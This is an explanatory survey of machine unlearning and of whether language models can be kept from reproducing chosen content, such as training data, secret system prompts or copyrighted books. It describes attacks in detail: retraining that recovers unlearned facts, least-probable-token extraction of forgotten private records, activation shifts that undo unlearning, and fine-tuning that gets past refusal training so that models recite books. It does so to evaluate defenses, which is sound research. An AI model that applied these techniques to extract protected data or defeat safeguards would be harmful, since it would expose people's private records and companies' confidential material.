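# Can a language model be made unable to reproduce chosen content while keeping its other abilities?

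## What conditioning is, and the prediction that it cannot be disabled selectively

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is for any given text. These probabilities depend on what the network learned from its training text and on the text it is given when it is used. Computing the next word's probabilities from the preceding text is called conditioning.

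The conditioning that makes a model useful also makes it repeat things. A model that can continue contracts in general can sometimes continue one particular contract word for word. A model that follows a confidential instruction has that instruction in its input and can print it. Authors, people whose personal details ended up in training data, and companies with secret prompts would like a model that keeps its abilities but cannot reproduce their material. The pessimistic prediction is that nobody can switch off repetition for chosen content alone, because repeating a text and using it draw on the same ability.

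### How a model generates text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones. More precisely, the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In the book's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. A chatbot produces a reply by repeating this process a few hundred times.

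In symbols, each turn computes

$$p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$ are the tokens so far (the context) and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers inside the network, which run from under a billion to many trillions. Training sets the weights. It goes through an enormous body of text and nudges $\theta$, over and over, so that the tokens that actually came next get a higher probability. Then the weights stay put. Prompting, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, updates none of them; it changes only the context and the network's internal activations.

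A hypothetical dental-supply company trained a customer-service model on its old contracts, including one in which a clinic called Harlow pays 41 dollars a box for gloves. The company also wrote a system prompt, a block of instructions that the software places before the customer's message without showing it to the customer. It includes this rule: "Never offer a discount above 15 percent." Harlow's price is content in the weights, and the discount limit is content in the context.

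The difference matters when the company wants to remove something. If an employee deletes the line about discounts, the limit is gone from the next conversation, and the model can no longer respect it. There is no such line to delete for the 41 dollars, because any change the contract made was to weights that the model also uses for grammar, arithmetic and the other contracts.

A language model uses context through attention. At each position $i$, the network scores the current token against itself and every earlier token by comparing the current token's query vector with each token's key vector. It converts the scores into proportions $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to one. It then sums the tokens' value vectors, weighted by these proportions, which Jurafsky and Martin write as $\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$. A reply about discounts can therefore draw on a "15" several hundred tokens back, and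 nothing in the formula marks that token as confidential.

### Suppression and removal

Suppose the company trains the model further and it stops answering questions about Harlow's price. The price may only be suppressed, meaning that it no longer comes out in ordinary use but a determined person could still get at it. Or it may have been removed, meaning that nobody could recover it more easily than from a model that never saw the contract. A customer chatting with the model couldn't tell which had happened.

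Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) base their critique in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* on this distinction. Unlearning research tries to make a trained model behave as if it had not learned certain data. They observe that most unlearning methods for generative models only suppress unwanted outputs. These methods use extra training or a filter around the model to make such outputs less likely, but they don't guarantee that the model could never produce them.

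*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), gives a formal definition of removal. Let $\mathcal{D}_r$ be the training data without the Harlow contract, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the training procedure, including its randomness. Exact unlearning requires the edited weights to have the same probability distribution as $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_r)$, the weights produced by training without the contract. Agreement on a finite list of test questions is not enough. Xu and colleagues also warn that deleting a record from a database, a cache or a stored memory does not by itself undo its influence elsewhere. For example, the company can erase the contract from its document archive without changing the model's weights.

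The obvious way to meet the definition is to retrain the model from scratch without the contract. Researchers often call this the "gold standard". Bogen and colleagues keep the quotation marks, with good reason, because someone has to decide which documents to leave out. That could mean only the contract, or also the invoices and the email in which a salesman complains about the 41 dollars. If too few documents are removed, the model can still learn the price, and if too many are removed, it can't learn to discuss gloves. Their example from images is CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training data held no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It could still generate him because he appeared in people's personal photographs.

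A model that never had the content can also be surprisingly close to having it. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, withheld the training signal for single skills from models of chess, Othello, web text and a few other domains. A chess model with no explicit training in answering a check ranked the legal replies almost as well as a model with that training. When the withheld data was added later, models learned the skill from a small fraction of the data an untrained model needs, and that fraction shrank as the models progressed. Even perfect removal of a skill could therefore achieve very little. Harlow's price is different, because a model can't work out what one clinic paid for gloves from general progress in English and arithmetic. A model that never had the price can only guess, which makes it a demanding standard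 for removal.

### Exact, paraphrased and statistical reproduction

"Reproduce" is as ambiguous as "remove". In exact reproduction, or verbatim copying, the model prints the contract clause token for token. In paraphrase, it might tell a customer that a clinic named Harlow got its gloves for a little over forty dollars. In statistical reproduction, it might never mention Harlow but still quote prices that cluster oddly around 41. No single sentence reveals the number, but someone who collects enough replies can infer that the model contains it. All three count as leakage because the output depends on the protected content in a way an observer can learn from.

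Exact reproduction is the only one of these that a simple program can rule out. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language* (2022) describes MemFree decoding, which checks at every step whether the next token would complete a sequence of some fixed length found in the training set, and if so picks a different token. This is guaranteed to block verbatim copying of training text without changing the weights, but the model can still produce a near copy.

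How much this matters depends on who is complaining. US copyright, as Bogen and colleagues explain, protects expression but not facts or ideas, so a publisher's case gets weaker as the wording moves away from the original, though it doesn't disappear, because courts consider substantial similarity. Rewording doesn't help the dental supplier, because a customer can still learn the discount limit from a paraphrase.

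### What a tester can get at

Whether content can be recovered depends on who is trying and what means they have. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. For questions about reproduction, it helps to divide grey-box access into two kinds.

| Access | What the tester can do | Applied to Harlow's price |
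|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Send messages and read replies | Ask for the price in fifty different ways |
| Token probabilities | See how probable the model finds each token | Feed in the start of the clause and compare "41" with "40" and "42" |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Train on a few other contracts, then ask again |
| Weights | Run, inspect and alter the whole network | Cut out the refusal behaviour, or search the activations |

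According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party evaluators today have only black-box access. Charnock and colleagues note that such testing samples only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and that the result depends on how clever the tester's prompts are. Passing a chat-only test is therefore, at best, evidence that the model suppresses the content.

Token probabilities can reveal content that a model refuses to state. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) assumes an auditor who cannot see the weights but can submit any text and get back the probability of each token in it. To check what the model learned from fine-tuning, the auditor compares these probabilities with those from the version before fine-tuning. The dental supplier's model may refuse every question about Harlow but still, given the clause up to the dollar sign,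 assign "41" a much higher probability than neighbouring numbers.

These levels are not strictly cumulative, since a company may sell fine-tuning but hide the probabilities. With an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, everybody has the access described in the bottom row of the table. The weights alone don't help with the discount limit, because it isn't in them. For that, a tester needs to observe the network's activations while the system prompt is loaded, which normally only the company or its hosting provider can do.

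### Three claims that can fail separately

No one seems to have made the prediction in its general form. Parts of it appear in separate literatures as three different claims, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

Claim A is that content in the weights cannot be removed afterwards without wider damage. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* supports this claim. It found that a model is more likely to memorise sequences it predicts well in general, and concluded that memorising is probably tied to the ability to model language at all. According to the same paper, Claim A would be false if memorised text sat in a small, separate set of the model's internal representations, because one could then remove it and leave the rest alone.

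Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, wrote down what a refutation would have to look like. With $\theta_0$ the original weights and $\theta$ the edited ones, they require

$$\Delta U_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\theta_0) \le \epsilon, \qquad \max_{a,\,f}\; M_f(\text{cast}(a(\theta))) \le \tau.$$

On the left, the loss in abilities worth keeping must stay under a limit $\epsilon$. On the right, $M_f$ is the model's score on the target content when the tester asks in format $f$. The term $a$ is an attack, such as a small amount of retraining, that stays within some budget, and "cast" rounds the weights to the precision used in deployment. The score must stay under $\tau$ for the worst combination of format and attack. The budget has to be finite because an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model.

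None of the methods tested on public models of up to 8 billion parameters passed. Two versions of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, trained to refuse, declined all 159 held-out geography questions. But when asked to judge candidate answers with a yes or no, they picked the true answer 90.8 percent of the time when it was among the candidates, compared with 96.2 percent for the original model. This is strong evidence that the facts had survived, although the method was useless as an attack because the weaker model that supplied the candidates did about as well by itself. In another experiment, five edits confined to a single layer cut the ability to program in Perl about in half without exceeding the limits on damage to Python and Bash. Training on eight examples restored at least half of the ability that each edit had removed.

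The strongest evidence against this prediction comes from *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026). Its method, LOCUS, tries to locate the components that carry a hazardous capability and edits them in directions that overlap little with other capabilities. Across three model families, it kept about 95 percent of measured general utility, and the capability came back more slowly under retraining. Retraining could still restore the capability, however, and the paper leaves open whether permanent deletion is possible. The result also shows that Claim A must specify how much loss counts as "wider damage", since a 5 percent loss counts if $\epsilon$ is 1 percent but not if it is 10 percent.

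Claim A includes the word "afterwards" because some models are designed from the start to make removal possible. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) presents an architecture that isolates training sources from one another. It averaged 0.560 on four standard benchmarks, against 0.555 for an ordinary model of the same size, so the isolation did not measurably reduce performance. Scores this low suggest that the models were small, and the result could differ for larger ones. The result does not contradict Claim A, but it makes the claim less useful to a company that has not yet trained its model.

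Even if a later method cleanly removed the Harlow contract from the model, the discount limit would be as exposed as before. And if a customer pasted the contract back into the chat, the model could use it, as Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argued in *UnUnlearning* (2024). Both problems come from text in the context, where the other two claims apply.

Claim B is that no one can remove a model's general ability to copy from its context while preserving its useful reading of that context. Researchers have traced part of the copying to induction heads, attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to come next. Refuting Claim B would take a model that fails to repeat random strings from its prompt (random, so that the weights cannot supply them) but still answers questions about supplied documents and follows instructions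 as well as it did before. The failure should also persist after a little retraining, because otherwise the ability has only been suppressed. The reading tasks need to be chosen carefully, since Claim B is true by definition if useful reading includes tasks that require copying, such as a customer-service model repeating order numbers.

*SCALPEL* (2026) edited a one-billion-parameter Llama model to remove 24 abilities, one at a time. Removing "Memory & Context" lowered accuracy on that task from 75.0 to 41.7 percent. The model's general capability score also fell, from 0.497 to 0.422, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 11.1 to 18.0. This is a lot of side damage for a partial removal, which fits Claim B. But testing Claim B requires knowing whether copying got worse while reading did not, and a single score for memory and context doesn't measure them separately.

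Claim C is that a model cannot use a given text in its context and yet be unable to reveal it. This claim should matter most to a company with a secret prompt. The idea behind it appears in *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models*, which searches inside models for hidden facts on the premise that a model must represent a secret internally to act on it.

For statistical reproduction, Claim C is nearly a matter of logic. If the model uses the limit, some customer messages will get replies with different probabilities under a limit of 15 than under a limit of 20. A customer who can send those messages often enough will be able to tell the two limits apart. If the probability of some reply differs by $\delta$ between them, this takes on the order of $1/\delta^2$ tries. It takes far fewer if the model, or a human clerk with the same instruction, applies the limit reliably. The customer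 can then ask for 50 percent, then 25, then 12, and so on, and find any whole-number limit from 0 to 100 in seven questions.

So an experiment can refute Claim C only for information beyond the limit itself. The system prompt might also include the supplier's 22 percent margin, or the fact that the rule was introduced after a dispute with Harlow. A patient customer could work out the limit even from a ten-line program that rejects any discount above 15 percent, but could not get those other facts from it because the program doesn't contain them. A language model would refute Claim C if it had the full prompt in its context, haggled correctly, and revealed no more than the ten-line program would to testers with a stated level of access. This seems conceivable if testers can only chat with the model, but much harder to imagine if they can read its activations while the prompt is loaded.

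## Unlearned facts tested by retraining on related facts

Suppose the dental supplier wants its model to forget what every clinic pays. An engineer runs an unlearning method, asks about Harlow and gets gibberish. If Claim A is right, either the prices are still in the weights or the model has lost much else along with them. Asking more questions won't settle which, so researchers retrain the model on some of the unlearned facts and see whether the others come back.

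### How unlearning methods work

Most methods continue training from the existing weights, with two goals that pull against each other. Leaving out an optional penalty for straying far from the original weights, Xu and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

$$J(\theta) = \lambda_f L_f(\theta) + \lambda_r L_r(\theta).$$

The first term falls as the model forgets the forget set, here the contracts. The second falls as the model gets better at the retain set, a sample of what it should keep. The two $\lambda$s weight the two terms, and the methods differ mainly in how they define $L_f$.

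The simplest definition gives gradient ascent. Ordinary training shifts the weights to lower the loss, the negative log-probability of each token that actually came next. Gradient ascent shifts them the other way, so each pass over the Harlow contract makes "41" less probable. But a negative log-probability has no upper limit, so the procedure has no natural stopping point, and on its own it can ruin the model. Gradient difference protects the other data by adding the ordinary loss on the retain set, with a coefficient $\alpha$:

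$$L_{\text{GD}} = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}.$$

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used gradient difference to make a small bilingual model forget Korean. Its loss on Korean text rose from 3.5 to more than 30, while its loss on English barely changed from 4.9. A model that picked at random from the roughly 256,000 tokens in this vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.5. The edited model therefore gives real Korean text far lower probabilities than random guessing would, and an attacker can look for this difference.

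Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, limits the overshoot. Its loss on a text $x$ is

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability the model now gives the text, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability it gave before unlearning, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. Once the first probability is far below the second, the loss flattens out near zero and the pushing stops.

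RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the network's internal activations instead of its output. The engineer picks a layer and draws one random vector $u$. For every token $t$ in the forget set, training pulls the layer's activation $h(t)$ towards $c\,u$, a scaled copy of that vector, by minimising $\sum_t \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2$. A second term keeps the activations on retained text close to their original values. The later layers then receive noise when a question is about a forgotten subject, but should handle other questions much as before.

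### The retraining test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, wanted a test that could distinguish removal from suppression. They started with a definition. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, the weights of a model that had truly unlearned the answer should not be predictably different. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ and the answer $Y$ must be zero: $I(U(\theta);Y)=0$. Nobody can compute this for a large network, so they estimated it with an attack:

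1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, and split them at random into two sets, T and V.
2. Unlearn both sets.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
4. Measure its accuracy on V.

The facts used for retraining (T) contain nothing about the facts used for testing (V), so if accuracy on V rises after retraining, the information must have come from the weights. Earlier relearning tests mostly measured how fast a model regained the unlearned material when trained on it again, which made it hard to tell whether the model was recovering the material or learning it anew.

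The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each dataset had 628 facts in T and 157 in V. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with four-choice questions. They kept only unlearning runs that lowered accuracy on retained questions by at most 5 percent. The attacker tried six learning rates for up to six passes over T and kept the best score on V. This slightly overstates the attacker's success, because the best score is partly luck.

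They summarised each result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model, after retraining on T}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model, after retraining on T}}$$

Suppose the supplier holds out the prices of 157 clinics. After retraining on the other clinics, the original model gets 120 right and the unlearned model gets 108. The recovery rate is 108/120, or 90 percent. A model that had lost every price would still guess about 39 correctly, because each question has four choices. So complete removal would give a recovery rate of about 33 percent. Subtracting the 39 expected correct guesses from both scores gives 69/81, or 85 percent, which is a fairer measure of how much knowledge came back.

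Besides gradient difference and RMU, Deeb and Roger tried training on random incorrect answers. The results divide by how the model learned the facts:

| Dataset | Example of a fact | Learned in | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 | Pretraining | At least 88% for every method |
| MMLU, a general exam | A wattmeter's moving-coil circuit should have high resistance | Pretraining | At least 88% for every method |
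| WMDP-Deduped, hazardous knowledge | A Linux sandbox mode restricts system calls | Pretraining | At least 88% for every method |
| Random Birthdays, corrected | Aidan Li was born in 1965 | Fine-tuning | Under 35% for gradient difference and incorrect answers; high for RMU |

Stronger unlearning didn't remove the pretrained facts. On the Years dataset, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on retained questions fell to 25 percent, the level of guessing, and retraining still brought back most of the dates. This result is worse than Claim A predicts, because RMU damaged the model's other knowledge without removing the facts it targeted.

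Later work with other models and datasets has found similar results. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, unlearned facts about celebrities in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model until it got none of them right. They then retrained it on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose to 68 percent when the facts had been unlearned with gradient ascent, 53 percent with RMU and 48 percent with gradient difference, but only 18 percent with NPO. Even retraining on 1,000 unrelated instruction-following examples revived between 14 and 33 percent, depending on the unlearning method. A company could therefore bring back forgotten facts accidentally when it fine-tunes an unlearned model for another purpose.

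### The corrected birthdays

The first version of Deeb and Roger's paper reported recovering unlearned facts on all four datasets. An ICLR reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and a few names in the birthday dataset did appear more than once, with different birth years. Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, reran the experiments, and could no longer recover most of the birthdays that had been unlearned by gradient difference or by training on incorrect answers.

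A recovery rate under 35 percent is about the lowest this test can give. A control model that had never seen any of the birthdays scored at most 31.2 percent on V after retraining on T. The original model knew nearly all of them, so complete removal would give a recovery rate of about a third. As far as this test can detect, two simple methods removed the birthdays and reduced the model's accuracy elsewhere by at most 5 percent. If this result holds up, it is a counterexample to Claim A.

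Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, got mixed results with random birthdays. On Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent cut accuracy from 99.3 to 23.5 percent and retraining brought it back to 87.2, which contradicts Deeb and Roger's corrected result. On Zephyr 7B, gradient difference cut accuracy from 96.1 to 32.5 percent and retraining raised it only to 46.5, much closer to what Deeb and Roger found. The Llama numbers could be due to a copy of the dataset that still contained the duplicates, or to different unlearning settings.

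Deeb and Roger suspect that the birthdays are easier to remove than facts such as the date of a coronation because the model learned them through fine-tuning, which makes relatively superficial changes that further training can easily reverse. Pretraining may also present a fact in hundreds of documents and wordings, giving the model many ways to recall it, whereas the year of Aidan Li's birth appears in one artificial dataset and is connected to no other facts.

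Another explanation is that the birthdays are random, so a model has to memorise each one separately, and retraining on some might not affect whatever stores the others. The Years dataset counts against this. Knowing the exact year of one event is little help in predicting the year of another, yet retraining recovered those facts as readily as the exam questions. Mixing random birthdays into a pretraining corpus would distinguish between the two explanations. Only one corrected dataset exists so far, and the accompanying paper advises against relying on fine-tuned facts to judge an unlearning method.

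The supplier may still have reason for hope. Harlow's price is an arbitrary number, much like a birthday, and if the model learned it in a late round of fine-tuning, it fits the favourable case.

### Failed recovery and other attacks

A successful attack shows that the information was in the weights, provided a control rules out guessing, but a failed attack shows only that one procedure did not find it at the settings tried. Deeb and Roger note that their own test could fail, for example, if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, because retraining on T would then uncover the facts in T but leave those in V hidden.

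To check how serious this problem is, they taught a model birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, then unlearned some of them while freezing the first half, so the knowledge had to survive there. Accuracy fell to 35 percent on the forgotten birthdays and stayed at 82 percent on other people's. Retraining raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83 percent, so the test can detect at least one kind of fact-by-fact hiding. Retraining also defeated RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, after a wide search over learning rates. A narrower search might have led a tester to conclude that the knowledge had been removed.

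In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried a different attack on facts much like the birthdays. They invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, Canadian postcode and social insurance number, and fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 6,400 questions and answers about them. Both models learned the data perfectly. The researchers then applied five unlearning methods to a few of the records.

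The attack exploits this overshoot. If gradient ascent has pushed the right answer down to a very low probability, an attacker can look for it among the least probable outputs. Hu and colleagues gave the model the start of a sentence about a person's postcode, allowed only letters or digits where the postcode format requires them, and took the least probable character each time. In one example, the true postcode was N5J2E7. A model unlearned with gradient ascent plus a penalty for changing its other outputs gave a string of sevens, sixes and eights when asked normally, but choosing its least probable characters produced the true postcode.

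This method reportedly recovered up to 97 percent of the forgotten postcodes. That figure calls for some caution because the postcode test covered only five people, with four questions each, and scored answers by the share of wrong characters. But the control is convincing, since a model fine-tuned without those records did no better on postcodes or insurance numbers when the attacker chose the least probable characters. The attack also takes little compute, with no training and only one run of the network per character, so six for a postcode and nine for an insurance number. It does need the probabilities of very unlikely tokens, which a service that shows customers only the top few would not expose.

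Training the model to answer "I don't know" leaves the true answer's characters among the most probable of those permitted, so the attacker picks the most probable ones instead. On birth years, this cut the error score from 0.82 to 0.03, where 1 means being wrong by twenty years or more. NPO worked better, and neither simple attack recovered much. But a search that kept many candidate postcodes came closer to the truth than the same number of random guesses, so some information remained.

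Gradient difference on birth years is the closest match to Deeb and Roger's experiment. In one batch of runs, the new attack reduced the error there only from 0.69 to 0.44, which is still about nine years off and hardly better than guessing within the thirty-year range. When the same method was used on insurance numbers, the attack reduced the error from 0.93 to 0.16. The corrected birthdays may therefore really be gone from the model, but the same can't be assumed for another kind of record, or for the same record after a different method.

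Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, also studied facts taught by fine-tuning. They translated questions about 200 fictitious authors from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They fine-tuned models in one language, then made them unlearn facts about two authors at a time, in the same language or another. The main unlearning method trained the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer.

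How far the forgetting spread depended heavily on the languages used for learning and unlearning. When Qwen2.5-7B had learned the facts in English, unlearning them in English cut its English score from 93 to 3, but unlearning them in Chinese lowered it by only 7 points. When it had learned them in Russian, unlearning them in English lowered its Russian score of 95 by 10 points. A developer who unlearns only the English version of a record can therefore leave another version almost untouched. Surprisingly, when the model had learned the facts in Turkish, unlearning them in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points, even though it had scored only 11 when asked in English.

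Xiang and colleagues then tried to undo the unlearning without retraining the model. They made the fine-tuned model unlearn a different group of authors and recorded how its activations shifted on the same English questions. Subtracting that shift from the activations of the original unlearned model restored about half of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen and 90 percent in Gemma 2 9B. Subtracting random vectors of the same size restored much less. All the experiments ran on four H100 graphics processors, so a university lab could run them.

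These recovery figures are upper bounds, because the researchers tuned the strength of the correction on the forgotten questions themselves. The procedure is useful as a diagnosis rather than an attack, because it needs a copy of the model from before unlearning, and an attacker with that copy could get the facts from it directly. A correction computed from one group of authors brings back facts about another, which means that much of the unlearning must be a general shift that has little to do with the particular facts.

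### Why forgotten facts return together

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang and colleagues found something similar in individual neurons. They measured how much each neuron pushed the model towards or away from a forgotten answer. After unlearning, most of the push towards the answer remained, but other neurons had started to push against it. Damaging those opposing neurons would let the model give the answer again. The paper also proposes penalizing new opposition during unlearning, which limited recovery in the Llama model to about 15 percent.

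*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) gives a similar account, in which unlearning closes a retrieval pathway that many facts share, and retraining on a few of those facts reopens it for all of them. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied small networks that are simple enough to interpret directly. It found that fine-tuning on unrelated material could restore an erased concept, and that the weights moved almost straight back along the path they had taken during erasure.

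There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, broke a model's activations on the forget set into independent directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along each. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and ordinary unlearning makes most of its changes there. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the change along direction $k$ that retraining reverses after $T_r$ steps is about

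$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose one direction has a hundred times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 90 percent of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2 percent along the second.

Xiao and colleagues made a method that unlearns along the minor directions, and ran Deeb and Roger's test on questions about cyberattacks. The original Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.6 percent. After RMU it scored 28.7, and retraining brought it back to 54.6. Their best combination, which added an earlier technique that filters the dominant directions out of each weight update, scored 25.9 after unlearning and only 31.6 after retraining. After subtracting the 25 percent expected from guessing, an attacker could recover about nine tenths of the knowledge with RMU and about a fifth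 with the new combination. The combination also did less damage to the model's other abilities, lowering its MMLU score from 65.1 to 64.7, while RMU lowered it to 52.8. Most of the gain depended on the filtering technique. Without it, the new method improved RMU's result by less than a point.

This is the best evidence against Claim A for facts learned in pretraining, and other work also counts against the claim. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) replaced the usual weight-by-weight updates with updates that treat each weight matrix as a whole. Combined with NPO, this kept the model close to one that had never trained on the data, throughout a relearning attack that used a tenth of the forget set. But these results show only that particular attacks failed, and a different attack might succeed.

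A model can also resist recovery because unlearning broke it, so a low recovery rate is informative only if the model has been shown to still work. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked eleven unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points, while some of the others regained little because unlearning had already badly damaged their general behaviour.

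### Distillation after unlearning

Lee and colleagues instead discarded the old weights and used distillation, in which a new "student" network learns to reproduce the token probabilities of an existing "teacher". If the teacher has unlearned something, its outputs no longer show it, so the student has little to learn it from.

One experiment showed why a model's outputs alone can't prove that content has been removed. Researchers trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs, on both Korean and English text, until the two models' outputs nearly matched. When retrained on Korean, the bilingual model still learned it much faster than the English-only model did. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean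 about as fast as the English-only model. The two imitating models had behaved almost identically before the retraining, so the difference had to lie in the weights they started from.

A developer who had an English-only teacher wouldn't need unlearning, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary methods to make a model unlearn Korean, then distilled that model into a fresh network. They did the same with a 300-million-parameter model that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. In both settings, distillation made relearning considerably slower, in some cases nearly as slow as in a model trained without the unwanted data. The attacker could try ten learning rates and train for up to 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens for Korean.

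A fresh student needs about as many training steps as the original model. To save some of them, Lee and colleagues start the student from damaged weights instead of random ones:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ scales it, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (keep the unlearned weights) to 1 (discard them). Damaging the weights more makes the model more resistant to relearning but lengthens the repair. At its strongest setting, this variant matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data using 60 to 80 percent of the compute. It also required labels on only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it.

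These small models are counterexamples to Claim A if "afterwards" allows a developer to repeat most of the training. The evidence is weaker for a model that somebody else pretrained. When the method was used to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, it slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 percent on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect the cause was too little training, since they distilled on the equivalent of 0.015 percent of the original corpus. For a large developer, 60 percent of a pretraining run is very expensive. But developers often distil their models anyway to make them cheaper to run, and then the only extra cost is the unlearning beforehand.

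A single price might be harder to remove by distillation than a language. The student copies the teacher's probabilities, and a teacher unlearned by gradient ascent may give "41" a conspicuously low probability. If the distillation data includes sentences about Harlow, the student could learn to avoid the number too, and Hu and colleagues' attack might then work on the student as well. The supplier would do better with a teacher that gives every possible price the same probability, because the student would then have nothing about Harlow to copy.

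## Copyrighted books behind safety fine-tuning

Companies that sell access to large models mostly use filters and safety fine-tuning to keep the text of copyrighted books out of the output, rather than trying to make the models unlearn it. Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches a model to refuse or withhold certain outputs. A model trained this way may decline to recite a chapter of a novel and still have the chapter in its weights.

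### Wrappers

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked what fine-tuning does to an ability a network already has. Fine-tuning could delete the ability, strengthen a different one, or leave the original ability in place and change only what the network does with its result.

The researchers used networks small enough to analyze part by part. In the main experiment, a small transformer (the kind of network that language models use) learned to count letters in strings, and in one version it almost always had to count the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that always had exactly one more b than a, so the network could take the shortcut of still counting a's and adding one.

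The network seems to have learned the shortcut. After fine-tuning, it failed when asked for the number of a's. But when the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, it could count a's again and got worse at counting b's. A simple classifier could also still find the number of a's from the network's internal activations. Jain and colleagues call the added part a wrapper, a small, local change that transforms the output of an ability the network still has.

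Retraining on the original task also restored the ability. This took about 3,000 steps in the version with the shortcut, compared with 4,500 for a network that had started out counting only b's. It took far fewer steps when the original training had included plenty of b's. Fine-tuning did sometimes make deeper changes to the network. In one set-up, a higher learning rate and data without the shortcut changed which letters the network attended to.

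The researchers then repeated the test on language models that write children's stories, which they fine-tuned to stop writing plot twists. After one version of this training, 12 percent of the model's stories had a twist, the same as for a comparison model that had never been trained on twists. When both were then trained on stories with twists, the fine-tuned model reached 56 percent after 30 steps and the comparison model 31 percent. After 3,000 steps they were at 75 and 81 percent. Nearly all the percentages in this comparison are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories, which would make the gap at 30 steps a difference of four stories. The training loss is firmer evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps, the models that had once written twists reached a loss that the comparison models never reached.

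If safety fine-tuning is also a wrapper, then a little training on something else should be enough to make a chatbot recite books again.

### Eighty-one books and three production models

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Newer models have since overtaken them. All three refuse direct requests for long extracts from copyrighted books.

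The researchers fine-tuned each model to expand plot summaries into prose, as a company selling a writing assistant might reasonably do. They then gave the model summaries from books outside the fine-tuning data and compared its output with the real text. The test covered 81 books by 47 contemporary authors. For 30 of the books, the fine-tuning data came from the same author's other works. For the other 51, all by other writers, it came only from Haruki Murakami's books. As in Deeb and Roger's retraining test, the training data doesn't contain the answers, so any long passage the model reproduces must already have been in its weights.

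To score the results, Liu and colleagues define book memorisation coverage. They sample 100 outputs for each excerpt of the book and look for unbroken runs of at least $k$ words that an output shares with any part of the book. They discard phrases that also appear in the summary, because the model could have copied those from its prompt. Then

$$\text{coverage at } k = \frac{\text{words of the book that lie in at least one such run}}{\text{all words of the book}}.$$

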